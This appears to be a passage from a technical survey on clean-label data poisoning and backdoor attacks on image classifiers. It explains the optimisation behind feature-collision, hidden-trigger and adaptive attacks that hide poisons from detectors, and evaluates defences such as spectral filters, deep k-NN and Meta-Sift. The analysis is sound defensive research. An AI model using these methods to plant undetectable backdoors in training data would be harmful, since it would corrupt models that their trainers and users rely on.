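The 2021 survey by Guo and colleagues defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker supplies altered examples but the legitimate trainer assigns the labels. An attacker can do this by posting images on the web and waiting for a data-collection program to download them. Human reviewers are little help against such poisons. In a test cited by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that altered the image but not the label.

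With no wrong label to teach the model, a clean-label poison has to influence it in some other way.

### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe an attacker who wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a plane as a frog. The attacker cannot alter that photograph, called the target input, so the attack has no trigger and is not a backdoor in the strict sense. Instead, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a frog and changes its pixels slightly until its representation almost matches the plane's. The altered photograph p is the solution of

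p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the plane, b the original frog, and f(x) the representation of x in the layer before the output. The first term pulls the representation towards the plane. The second keeps the pixels close to those of the frog, and a larger β makes this restriction tighter. The algorithm alternates between the two: it takes a gradient step that brings f(x) closer to f(t), then moves the pixels part of the way back to b.

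A person sees a frog in p and labels it "frog". To fit that label, the model has to shift its boundary between planes and frogs until p is on the frog side. The target input lies at almost the same point, and nothing in training keeps it on the plane side because it is not in the training set.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, retraining the last layer of a pretrained network to distinguish dogs from fish. One poisoned image among 1,800 clean ones was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target input. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, but accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The setting favoured the attacker because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every image regardless of its position in feature space.

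A single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer. The early layers adjusted until the poisoned frog's representation was back among the other frogs, while the target plane's representation stayed among the other planes. They then made 50 poisons from different original images and mixed a copy of the target input into each at 30% opacity. The network could no longer separate all the poisons from the target input. In a test with birds and dogs, it classified the target bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

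The attacker also needs to know f, the network that computes the victim's representations, because an image that collides with the target in one network may not do so in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisons instead of placing one on top of it. The attacker computes the poisons on several substitute networks together, which makes them more likely to work on an unfamiliar one.

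### Hidden triggers and matched gradients

A clean-label backdoor has to work on any input with the trigger, not just on one photograph. Turner and colleagues make training images hard to classify and then paste the trigger onto them, where a defender could in principle see it. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) keep the trigger out of the training data entirely.

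In one experiment, the attacker wants the model to classify coffeepots with a small patch as Scottish deerhounds. The attacker alters photographs of deerhounds, by at most 16 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, until their representations resemble those of coffeepots with the patch. At every step, the algorithm picks new coffeepots and new positions for the patch, so the poisons spread over the region where the representations of patched coffeepots lie. A model that learns to classify this region as "deerhound" will also classify patched coffeepots that way, even though the patch never appeared in its training data.

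One hundred such poisons lowered the accuracy on patched images from 98.7% to 43.7%, averaged over ten pairs of classes. A BadNets attack with visible patches and wrong labels lowered it to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly weaker. These figures are for a model in which only the last layer learns from the poisoned data. The attack was weaker when Saha and colleagues retrained three layers.

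In *Narcissus*, according to Han and colleagues, the attacker trains a substitute model on public images plus examples of the target class, then searches for a single trigger pattern that pushes inputs strongly towards that class. The victim's model may therefore treat a poisoned image as an unusually typical member of its class rather than an outlier.

The Witches' Brew attack uses gradient matching. The attacker computes the weight change that would make the model misclassify the target input, then alters correctly labelled images until their gradients point in the same direction. Ordinary training on those images then causes the misclassification. The method does not aim for any particular position in representation space. Sleeper Agent plants a hidden trigger in the same way, by matching the gradient for triggered images.

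### What a filter sees within one class

A single poison barely affects a filter that compares images within one class. Suppose the class has 900 clean images with a variance of 1, and the poison lies ten standard deviations from their mean. The poison adds only about 0.11 to the variance in its direction. Giving it its own cluster in k-means would reduce the average squared distance to the cluster centers by the same amount.

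Training the base model on the suspect data can also hide a poison from the usual filters, which inspect the network after training. In the experiment with a single poisoned frog image, the frog's activations were close to the plane's only before the network had trained on the frog. After training, they were back among those of the other frogs.

An attack with more poisons is not necessarily easier to detect. The poisons start from different images, and the limit on pixel changes may stop them partway between their own class and the target region, so they need not form a compact cluster. If they did reach another class, they would be far from the clean examples with their label, and a filter that measures distance from the class mean could find them.

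SPECTRE's results on the attacks of Turner and colleagues show that clean labels alone do not make a backdoor hard to find. The poisoned images in those attacks all share a visible trigger.

### One hundred poisons among 800 images

Saha and colleagues tested the spectral filter on their own attack. For each of the ten pairs, they ran it on the poisoned class, which had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and removed the 15% of images with the highest scores.

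| Pairs of classes | Images removed | Poisoned images among them |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs | 135 each | 0 |
| One pair | 135 | 55 |
| One pair | 135 | 8 |

Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would catch 15 poisons on average, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of separation between poisoned and clean images, but if the two groups were thoroughly mixed, the filter should have caught about 15. Catching none suggests that the poisons lay closer to the class mean along the principal direction than clean images typically did.

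The poison in the earlier stretched-cloud example has this property. If the same thing happened here, whitening might have exposed the poisons. SPECTRE did not yet exist, and the test included no other filter that whitens.

The setup also prevented the amplification that spectral signatures depend on. Only the last layer learned from the poisoned data, so training could not strengthen any earlier layer's response to the poison. The result is therefore weak evidence about hidden triggers in networks trained from scratch.

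### The deep k-nearest-neighbour filter

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, compare each image with images from every class. A poisoned frog next to a plane may be hard to notice among frogs, but most of its neighbours are planes. The filter works as follows:

1. It computes the representation of every training image in the layer before the output.
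2. For each image, it finds the k nearest others by Euclidean distance, whatever their labels.
3. It keeps the image if its label is the most common one among those neighbours, or ties for most common, and discards it otherwise.

The choice of k depends on the number of poisons. If n poisons gather around a target input, each has at most n − 1 others nearby. With k = 2n, at least n + 1 of its neighbours are clean, and if those are all planes, "plane" is the majority label. With five poisons and k = 10, the vote is at least six to four, and in tests with that many poisons, the filter's success rate began to level off at about k = 10.

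A defender does not know n, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. With much larger values, the filter discards clean images. In a dataset with 50 images per class, a frog can have at most 49 other frogs as neighbours. Once k is about 100, its neighbourhood may also include all 50 ships, outnumbering the frogs and causing the filter to discard an ordinary frog. Accuracy after retraining fell slightly when k exceeded twice the class size and sharply when it exceeded four times that size.

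Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 16 sets of 50 feature collision poisons and 102 sets of five convex polytope poisons. The table compares the filter with one that removes the images farthest from their class mean.

| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
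| Feature collision | Distance from class mean | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from class mean | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

The distance filter did almost as well against the convex polytope attack, though it discarded twice as many clean images. Against feature collision, it could remove only 1% of each class, or about 50 images. That was roughly the number of poisons, so every clean image it removed left a poison in the training set.

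Both tests computed the representations with a network trained only on clean data, which is a strong assumption. For the convex polytope attack, the network trained on 48,000 clean images, while the set to be filtered had about 500. The assumption is realistic for a defender who downloads a trustworthy pretrained network and adapts it with a few images of unknown origin. If the defender has to train the whole network on suspect data, the poisons might move back among images with the same label, as the single frog did, and their labels would then match their neighbours' labels.

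### When the neighbours confirm a poison's label

The filter can miss poisons that are close together if k is too small. Suppose 100 poisons form a tight cluster in the middle of the planes and the defender sets k to 50. The 50 neighbours of each poison may then all be other poisons, in which case the filter keeps the entire cluster.

The filter can also miss a poison when classes differ in size, even with a large k. For example, a poisoned image labelled "ship" may have features close to those of the frogs. If the dataset has only 30 frogs and 50 images in every other class, then with k = 100 the poison has at most 30 frogs among its neighbours. The other 70 neighbours can include all 49 remaining images labelled "ship", so ships can outnumber frogs. In Peri and colleagues' experiments, the filter became less reliable when the target's true class was smaller than about 70% of the size of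 the others. Duplicating images in the small class until all classes were the same size restored nearly perfect results.

More recent tests by Han and colleagues were far less favourable. They made 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 with each of three attacks and limited how much any pixel value could change, measured on a scale of 255. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Attack | Largest pixel change | Poisons removed by deep k-NN | Attack success before | Attack success after |
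|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 34.0 | 15% | 0% |
| Feature collision | 22 | 115.2 | 35% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 64.5 | 100% | 20% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 219.2 | 95% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 19.0 | 75% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 22 | 56.4 | 100% | 5% |

Han and colleagues set k to the class size of 5,000, ten times the number of poisons, so the poisons did not outnumber their neighbours. Most poisons probably stayed close to their own class. A larger pixel change lets the attacker move an image further, and the filter found more poisons as the limit on that change rose. Gradient matching does not require a poison to approach another class, which may be why the filter found so few.

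Which poisons the researchers counted also matters. Peri and colleagues counted only sets of poisons that had succeeded against an undefended model. Han and colleagues counted every set, including the many feature collision attacks that failed even without a defense. A poison that never reached the target input is harder for this filter to find but less dangerous.

Removing 19 of 500 gradient-matching poisons lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 10%. This may be partly because the filter mainly removes the few effective poisons that Yang and colleagues identified when they developed EPIC.

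Another possible explanation is that some difference in training, other than the deleted images, weakened the attack. The retrained models' accuracy was 89.7%, against 94.9% without a defence, although the filter had deleted only about 205 of 50,000 images. Deleting so few images should not lower accuracy by five points, so some other difference probably did. The Tiny ImageNet results raise the same doubt. Deep k-NN and SAGE, the method Han and colleagues propose, each deleted about 200 of 100,000 images, yet accuracy after retraining was 55.8% with one and 61.7% with the other.

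### Newer detectors on Narcissus and Sleeper Agent

SAGE also relies on a vote among similar images, but only the expert-confirmed images vote, and they vote on whether an image is poisoned instead of on its class. An image's score is

Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ sⱼ),

where gⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a confirmed clean image, sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the two representations, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The representations come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, so the poison cannot influence them.

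By default, SAGE uses 22 confirmed images for CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each class and two poisons. When Han and colleagues drew the clean images at random rather than evenly across classes, the method wrongly discarded between 1,500 and 2,200 images instead of a few hundred.

They also tested backdoors that poison 10% of the target class, including Narcissus and Wicked-BadNets, which uses an ordinary patch but selects the images on which it will be most effective.

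| Filter | Narcissus: attack success | Narcissus: clean accuracy | Wicked-BadNets: attack success | Wicked-BadNets: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.2% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| SAGE | 13.1% | 92.8% | 27.2% | 94.9% |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 53.6% | 7.0% | 55.1% |

FLARE stopped both attacks but left a model that was wrong almost half the time. Activation clustering appears to work very well against Narcissus, though it lowers accuracy by five points. Han and colleagues do not report how many poisons it removed. It might have deleted much of the target class, including both poisoned and clean images. A model that rarely predicts that class would resist the attack but also misclassify many images that belong to the class.

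Lin and colleagues, who proposed the noise-based detector RPP, measured how many poisoned and clean images each method removed from a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was twice the size of the smallest. Activation clustering removed 3.6% of the Narcissus poisons and 21.6% of the clean images, which is worse than deleting images at random. The spectral filter removed 8.3% of the poisons and 7.7% of the clean images, about the same as random deletion. Both results fit the idea that a Narcissus trigger makes an image look typical of its class.

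The detectors ranked differently against Sleeper Agent. The spectral filter caught 60.0% of its poisons while discarding only 2.3% of the clean images. ASSET, a detector from 2023, found 89.0% of the Narcissus poisons but 30.5% of those from Sleeper Agent. RPP found 95.6% of the Narcissus poisons and 93.8% of the Sleeper Agent poisons, but it discarded 16.9% and 24.7% of the clean images, respectively. TED, which follows how an input's representation changes from layer to layer, found about 90% of the poisons in each attack and discarded 13% to 14% of the clean images.

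## Attacks designed to remove the separation

Clean-label attacks are designed mainly to get past people who check labels, and some leave the poisoned examples easy to separate from clean ones in representation space. An attacker who expects the defender to inspect representations can try to make those of poisoned and clean examples similar. How similar the attacker can make them depends on who trains the model.

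### Attackers who control training

An attacker who runs the training can add a penalty to the objective that grows with the difference between the representations of triggered inputs and those of clean inputs from the target class. Training then favors weights that hide the backdoor but keep it working. Qi and colleagues attribute this approach to Tan and Shokri (2020) and five later groups, and say that such attacks can make triggered and clean examples completely indistinguishable. The adaptive attack on Beatrix used a similar penalty, which ruined the model's accuracy at its strongest setting.

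These attacks mainly threaten people who receive a finished model. A defender who only collects data trains the base model with an ordinary objective that the attacker cannot change, so a data-only attacker has to achieve a similar effect through the images and labels. TaCT was an early attempt that used correctly labelled cover images, but SPECTRE still removed all of its poison in the CIFAR-10 tests by Qi and colleagues.

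### A trigger with two meanings

Qi and colleagues designed attacks that alter only the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to images from all classes, then gives a random subset of them the target label and leaves the correct labels on the rest. The triggers in the training data also vary from image to image and are weaker than the one the attacker later uses on the trained model.

The correctly labelled images work against both suspected causes of separation. The network would misclassify these images if its response to the trigger outweighed everything else, so training limits that response. A shortcut that depends only on the trigger would misclassify them too. With TaCT, the network can learn a fairly simple rule, such as "sticker plus stop sign". In this attack, the labels are chosen at random, so the network has to rely on details of individual images, and its representations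 mix the trigger with the content.

Suppose half the triggered images have the target label. A network that recognises both the trigger and the content can do no better than assign each of the two possible labels a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. To reach a lower loss, it has to memorise individual images.

This ambiguity also weakens the attack. If the attacker used the same trigger on test images, the network would have about as much evidence for the correct class as for the target class. A stronger trigger at test time provides more evidence for the target class than any of the correctly labelled training images did, which can make the network choose that class. Chen, Liu and colleagues had already used fainter triggers in training than at test time, but they did so to hide the poison from human reviewers.

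Varying the triggers keeps the poisoned images from forming one compact cluster. In the earlier two-dimensional example, 5% poison at a distance of six units added 1.71 to the variance in its direction. At three units, it would add only 0.43. If the poison were also split evenly across four perpendicular directions in a higher-dimensional space, it would add about 0.11 in each, which natural variation could easily hide.

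### Four detectors on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues built two versions, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, and compared them with the six earlier attacks. Every attack used 150 mislabelled images, about 3% of the target class. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Detector | Poison removed, six earlier attacks | Poison removed, Adaptive-Blend | Poison removed, Adaptive-Patch | Attack success after retraining, Adaptive-Blend | Attack success after retraining, Adaptive-Patch |
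|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE provides the clearest evidence, because it had removed nearly all the poison in every earlier attack. The failures of activation clustering are much weaker evidence, since it also missed all the poison in the ordinary blended attack and in ISSBA. SCAn also missed the ordinary blended attack. The spectral filter still did somewhat better than chance against the new attacks, removing 4.5% of the clean images and two to three times that share of the poison.

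The silhouette scores were also lower, at 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the earlier attacks. Accuracy on clean images was about 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for a network trained without poison.

Adaptive-Patch and the BadNets attack use different patches, which might have explained Adaptive-Patch's success. Qi and colleagues tested the Adaptive-Patch patches without the correctly labelled images. In that test, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison and SCAn removed 92.0%.

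In this comparison, the new attacks also use extra triggered images, because the count of 150 excludes those with correct labels. Qi and colleagues argue that these images cannot plant a backdoor by themselves. They also repeated the earlier attacks with 300 altered images each, the same total as Adaptive-Blend, and SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the mislabelled ones.

### What each part contributes

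Removing one part at a time from Adaptive-Blend shows that neither is enough alone.

| Version of the blended attack | Attack success before filtering | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Weaker, varied training triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Correctly labelled images only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

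The 52.1% success rate is close to the rate expected from the argument about ambiguous labels when the training and test triggers are the same. The weaker training triggers restore about two thirds of the lost success and also improve concealment.

Adding more correctly labelled images hides the poison better but weakens the backdoor. With 50 of them, SPECTRE removed 45.3% of the poison, and with 200 or more it removed none. The attack success rate before filtering fell from 89.0% without these images to 56.5% with 450.

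An attacker cannot get the same effect just by using less poison. When the ordinary blended attack used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them, and the attack's success rate fell to 8.7% after retraining.

Combining TaCT's labelling with varied triggers also failed. SPECTRE removed at least 90% of the poison, whether the attack used 50, 100 or 150 mislabelled images. This supports the idea that an attacker should draw the correctly labelled images at random from all classes, so that no simple rule about classes fits the labels.

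The principle carried over to another trigger. Qi and colleagues added correctly labelled images to an attack originally designed for federated learning, which uses several separate pixels as its trigger. The share of poison that SPECTRE removed fell from 64.0% to 10.0%, while the attack's initial success rate fell from 87.7% to 73.8%.

### Limits of the concealment

Adaptive-Blend needs enough poisoned images to succeed, but too many make it detectable. It succeeded only 18.1% of the time with 50 mislabelled images and 58.2% of the time with 100. With about 1,000, both attacks were significantly less well hidden. Qi and colleagues explain that with so many examples the network learns a strong response to the trigger despite the correctly labelled images. Adaptive-Patch works over a wider range of poison counts, since it succeeded 75.1% of the time with 50 mislabelled images.

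Even with 150 poisoned images, the attacks do not remove the separation completely. Qi and colleagues, who knew which images were poisoned, used a support vector machine to fit a linear boundary between the poisoned and clean images. The two groups lay much closer together than in earlier attacks, but a difference remained. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the boundary had 64 dimensions in which to separate only 150 poisoned images from the clean ones. A defender does not know which images are poisoned and would need another way to find the boundary. Confusion training, a later method, changes how the base model learns in order to find the poisoned images.

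The results also depend on the network. On MobileNet-V2, the spectral filter caught 3.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 2.7% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, no better than random deletion. On VGG-16, it caught 59.3% and 53.3%, while SPECTRE caught none. SPECTRE probably failed because it filtered the wrong class, rather than because its scores failed. It would be unlikely to miss every poisoned image in a class where a single direction exposes more than half of them.

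On German traffic signs, the spectral filter removed 43.0% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, but it also removed 17.9% and 25.4% of the clean images, respectively. The filter deletes the same number of images from every class, and class sizes vary greatly, so it may have caught some of the poison just by deleting much of a small class. On ten ImageNet classes, whose images are larger, SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones.

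Defences that do not look for clusters had mixed results on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse, which can also train the model to ignore the pattern it finds, lowered the success rate of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2% but left that of Adaptive-Blend at 72.4%. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the model guided by a copy fine-tuned on clean data, lowered the success rate to 19.5% for Adaptive-Patch and 9.5% for Adaptive-Blend, but accuracy on clean images dropped to about 81%. Both methods require some verified clean images.

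### Conflicting results from 2026

Lin and colleagues tested the same two attacks on CIFAR-10 and got nearly the opposite result. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each filter removed.

| Test | Spectral signatures, Adaptive-Patch | Spectral signatures, Adaptive-Blend | Activation clustering, Adaptive-Patch | Activation clustering, Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, ResNet-20 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
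| Qi and colleagues, VGG-16 | 53.3% | 59.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Lin and colleagues, classes of equal size | 85.9% | 83.6% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Lin and colleagues, largest class twice the smallest | 11.7% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 21.3% |

The removal threshold probably does not explain the gap in detection rates. Both groups describe a spectral filter that removes 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. Its false-removal rate in the balanced test was 6.7% for Adaptive-Patch and 8.2% for Adaptive-Blend, compared with 4.5% for both attacks in the ResNet-20 test. Removing a few more percent of the images could not raise the detection rate from about 10% to 85% unless the poisoned images also ranked much higher.

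The number of poisoned images could explain part of it. Lin and colleagues do not give that number for these tests, but the false-removal rates allow an estimate. With 150 poisoned images, the filter removes 225 images from each of ten classes, or 2,250 in all. This is 4.5% of the dataset, which matches the rate that Qi and colleagues report. If Lin and colleagues ran the filter in the same way, their rates imply about 240 poisoned images for Adaptive-Patch and 290 for Adaptive-Blend. Both are above 150 but far below the 1,000 at which concealment clearly degraded.

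Alternatively, Lin and colleagues may have removed 1.5 times the number of poisoned images from the whole dataset. Their rates would then imply roughly 5,000 poisoned images, which would easily explain the spectral result. But about half of the target class would then be poison, so activation clustering with the usual 35% limit should flag nothing. Lin and colleagues report that it caught about 90%, so the smaller numbers seem more likely.

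Lin and colleagues also required every attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Adaptive-Blend reached only 76.5% in the original tests, so their version of it must have been stronger, and spectral signatures usually work better against stronger attacks. This difference cannot explain the result for Adaptive-Patch, which had already reached 97.5%.

That leaves training as a plausible cause, since Lin and colleagues used a different network, PreActResNet-18, and a different optimiser. Switching to VGG-16 can raise the spectral filter's detection rate by more than 40 percentage points with the same number of poisoned images. However, activation clustering still found nothing on VGG-16, so the network may not be the whole explanation. The two groups may also have built the attacks differently. When the original Adaptive-Patch was built without the correctly labelled images, for instance,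 the spectral filter removed 62.7% of its poison.

Lin and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates in the last row of the table to unequal class sizes. But if they ran the spectral filter on every class, its false-removal rates in that row imply only about 50 to 70 poisoned images, so the amount of poison may also have changed. The two papers agree that the attacks can evade these filters, but not on how often this happens in an ordinary, balanced dataset.

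### Poison without a trigger in the training images

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without placing a trigger in any training image. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, consider dishonest crowdworkers who can change labels but not images. The attackers first train their own backdoored model on ordinary poisoned data. They then search for labels that would make training on unaltered images change a model's weights in almost the same way as the poisoned data did, and submit the wrong labels that scored highest in the search.

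Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels gave the attack a 99.4% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The poisoned images share no visible pattern, so the usual explanations for why poisoned images form a separate cluster do not apply directly. But the attack is not designed to hide the images in representation space, and a filter that compares each image with its neighbours might detect their wrong labels. The success rate is therefore not evidence that the attack evades detection.

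### Whether defenders test adaptive attacks

Newer attacks have had mixed success against these detectors. CatBack (2025) evaded Beatrix, but activation clustering detected 3S-Attack (2025). *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) lists another attack, Grond, as hard to detect in the input, the representations and the model's weights. It classifies Adaptive-Blend as hidden in the representations but not in the input, and WaNet as hidden in the input but not in the representations. A defence that works against one of these attacks in a test could therefore still fail against another.

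Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 at major security and AI conferences. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). They claim in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know the defence, but their own count does not support this.

The count also doesn't measure how demanding those tests were. For instance, when Tang and colleagues tried to evade SCAn, their search changed only the trigger pattern. Only nine of the 183 papers report measurements of how well the attacks are hidden. The five attacks the papers use most often all date from 2021 or earlier, so a defence can do well in the usual comparisons without facing either of the attacks by Qi and colleagues.

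Lin and colleagues tested their noise-based detector, RPP, against two attacks designed to evade it. One uses a very weak trigger and compensates with more poisoned examples. The other adds noisy triggered images with correct labels, similar to an idea from Qi and colleagues.

| Attack on RPP | Detection rate, equal classes | False-removal rate, equal classes | Detection rate, largest class 200 times the smallest | False-removal rate, largest class 200 times the smallest |
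|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak trigger | 99.7% | 15.9% | 46.5% | 23.0% |
| Added correctly labelled images | 90.0% | 6.8% | 59.7% | 26.4% |

RPP withstood both attacks well when the classes were equal in size, but missed around half of the poison when they were very unequal. Lin and colleagues say that withstanding these two possible strategies does not establish robustness against every adaptive attacker. Both attacks use a BadNets trigger, which is among the easiest to detect, so an attacker with a subtler trigger might do better.

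## Cleaning data with a model trained on that data

Most of the filters described so far take their features from a base model trained on data that includes the attacker's examples. The attacker therefore influences the features that the defender uses to search for poison. But poisoned images separate from clean ones largely because the network learns the trigger, so a base model that is free of this influence and never learns the backdoor may not separate them.

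Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, call the usual procedure a post-hoc workflow, in which the defender lets the attack succeed and then looks for its traces. They argue that the defender should instead choose a training procedure that makes the poison visible. The best procedure can't do worse than ordinary training, since that is one of the options. However, a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't measure which procedure is best.

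### What the base model makes visible

The choice of network alone can determine whether a filter works. Qi and colleagues designed attacks to suppress latent separation, and these attacks defeated every filter the team tested on ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters. The later study used the same attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters.

| Filter | Adaptive-Patch removed, ResNet-20 | Adaptive-Patch removed, ResNet-18 | Adaptive-Blend removed, ResNet-20 | Adaptive-Blend removed, ResNet-18 |
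|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 10.0% | 1.1% | 13.3% | 51.6% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 0% | 77.8% | 6.9% | 90.2% |

With the larger network, SPECTRE also discarded 2% of the clean images, or about 1,000. If they all came from the target class, randomly deleting that many images from it would have removed only about a fifth of the poison, so SPECTRE's scores must have helped distinguish poisoned images from clean ones.

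Results also vary by chance from run to run. Against the blended attack on CIFAR-10, activation clustering removed an average of 65.6% of the poison over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. Those figures are consistent with two runs that removed nearly all of the poison and one that removed none. A defender who trains a single base model cannot tell which of these outcomes they got.

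The defender must also decide when to inspect the data. Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned frog lay close to the planes before the network trained on it and among the frogs afterwards, so inspecting the data before training would have given a different result from inspecting it afterwards. Checking the loss early in training helps to detect triggers that the network learns quickly, but relying on low loss to identify poison can backfire. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) stopped training after five epochs and kept the 1,000 images with the highest loss, on the theory that poison has a low loss early on. When a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random, about 90% of the images they kept had wrong labels.

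### Poison that survives the first pass

A filter can remove almost all the poisoned examples and still leave a working backdoor. The table shows results from Qi and colleagues for the blended attack on German traffic signs, averaged over three runs.

| Filter | Poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.7% | 72.9% |
| Activation clustering | 95.6% | 71.8% |
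| SCAn | 95.5% | 37.0% |
| SPECTRE | 98.7% | 14.6% |

Activation clustering and SCAn removed the same share of the poison, but the backdoor was about twice as effective after activation clustering. Part of the gap may be chance, since SCAn's result varied a lot between runs. Removing a smaller share of the poison is enough to weaken other attacks. On the same traffic signs, activation clustering removed only 80.2% of SIG's poison, but this lowered the attack's success rate from 52.9% to 8.5%. SIG is a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern.

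Repeating the filter becomes less effective because each pass leaves less poison for the next one to find. In the earlier two-dimensional example, 5% poison at a distance of six units adds 1.71 to the variance in its direction. Suppose the class has 5,000 images and the first pass removes 200 of the 250 poisoned ones. The remaining 50 are about 1% of the class and add only 0.37, so ordinary differences among the clean images can hide them more easily. The retrained network may also respond less strongly to the trigger. If 50 images are enough for the attack, the backdoor still works after the filter has stopped finding poison.

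Repetition did help Sever, because removing some outliers exposed others that the classifier had fitted.

### How clean a reference set has to be

A defender with some trustworthy examples can use them, rather than the suspect set, to learn what clean data looks like. SCAn and several other detectors assume such a reference set, which a defender might build by photographing and labelling a few hundred objects. But many training sets come entirely from the web or outside suppliers, and then the reference images have to come from the same suspect source.

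Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when a few poisoned images get into the reference set.

| Defence | Purpose | Poison in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
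| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |

Drawing the reference images at random is therefore risky, and a larger sample is riskier. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing no poison. For a sample of 1,000, the chance is less than 0.01%.

In the test by Zeng and colleagues mentioned earlier, human annotators missed more than 86% of the clean-label poisons but only 10.8% of the dirty-label ones, which had altered images and wrong labels. At those rates, inspecting 1,000 images that include ten poisons would leave about one poison if all ten were dirty-label, or about nine if all were clean-label, and eight were enough to defeat I-BAU.

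### Sifting a clean subset out of poisoned data

Finding a few images that are certainly clean is easier than finding all the poison, because the defender can ignore every doubtful case. Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, starts from the idea that a model trained only on clean data should do badly on poison. It looks for a subset B of the data that solves

B* = argmax_B Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over the examples z outside B,

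where L is the loss and θ(B) are the weights that a model learns from B. In other words, the model trains on B, and B is a good choice if the model then fails on everything else. B has to contain at least half the data, so the method assumes that most examples are clean.

Testing every possible subset is out of the question, so Meta-Sift approximates the search:

1. It trains a model on the whole dataset for one epoch.
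2. It makes one more pass, during which a small second network learns to turn each example's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. Examples with high weights count towards training, and the others count towards the test.
3. It repeats both steps to get five such pairs of networks.
4. It crops, rotates, flips and blurs each image at random, computes a weight with each pair, and averages the weights.
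5. It keeps the images with the highest average weights in each class.

These networks also train on the poisoned data, but only briefly, and they need to be accurate only for the top-ranked images. The whole process took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 5,411 seconds to train one ordinary model.

Against all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected contained no poison. One of the methods it outperformed is circular because it relies on a model trained on the suspect data. That method uses the model to reconstruct a typical image of each class, then selects the real images closest to the reconstruction. Under the Narcissus attack, all 100 images it selected from the target class were poisoned.

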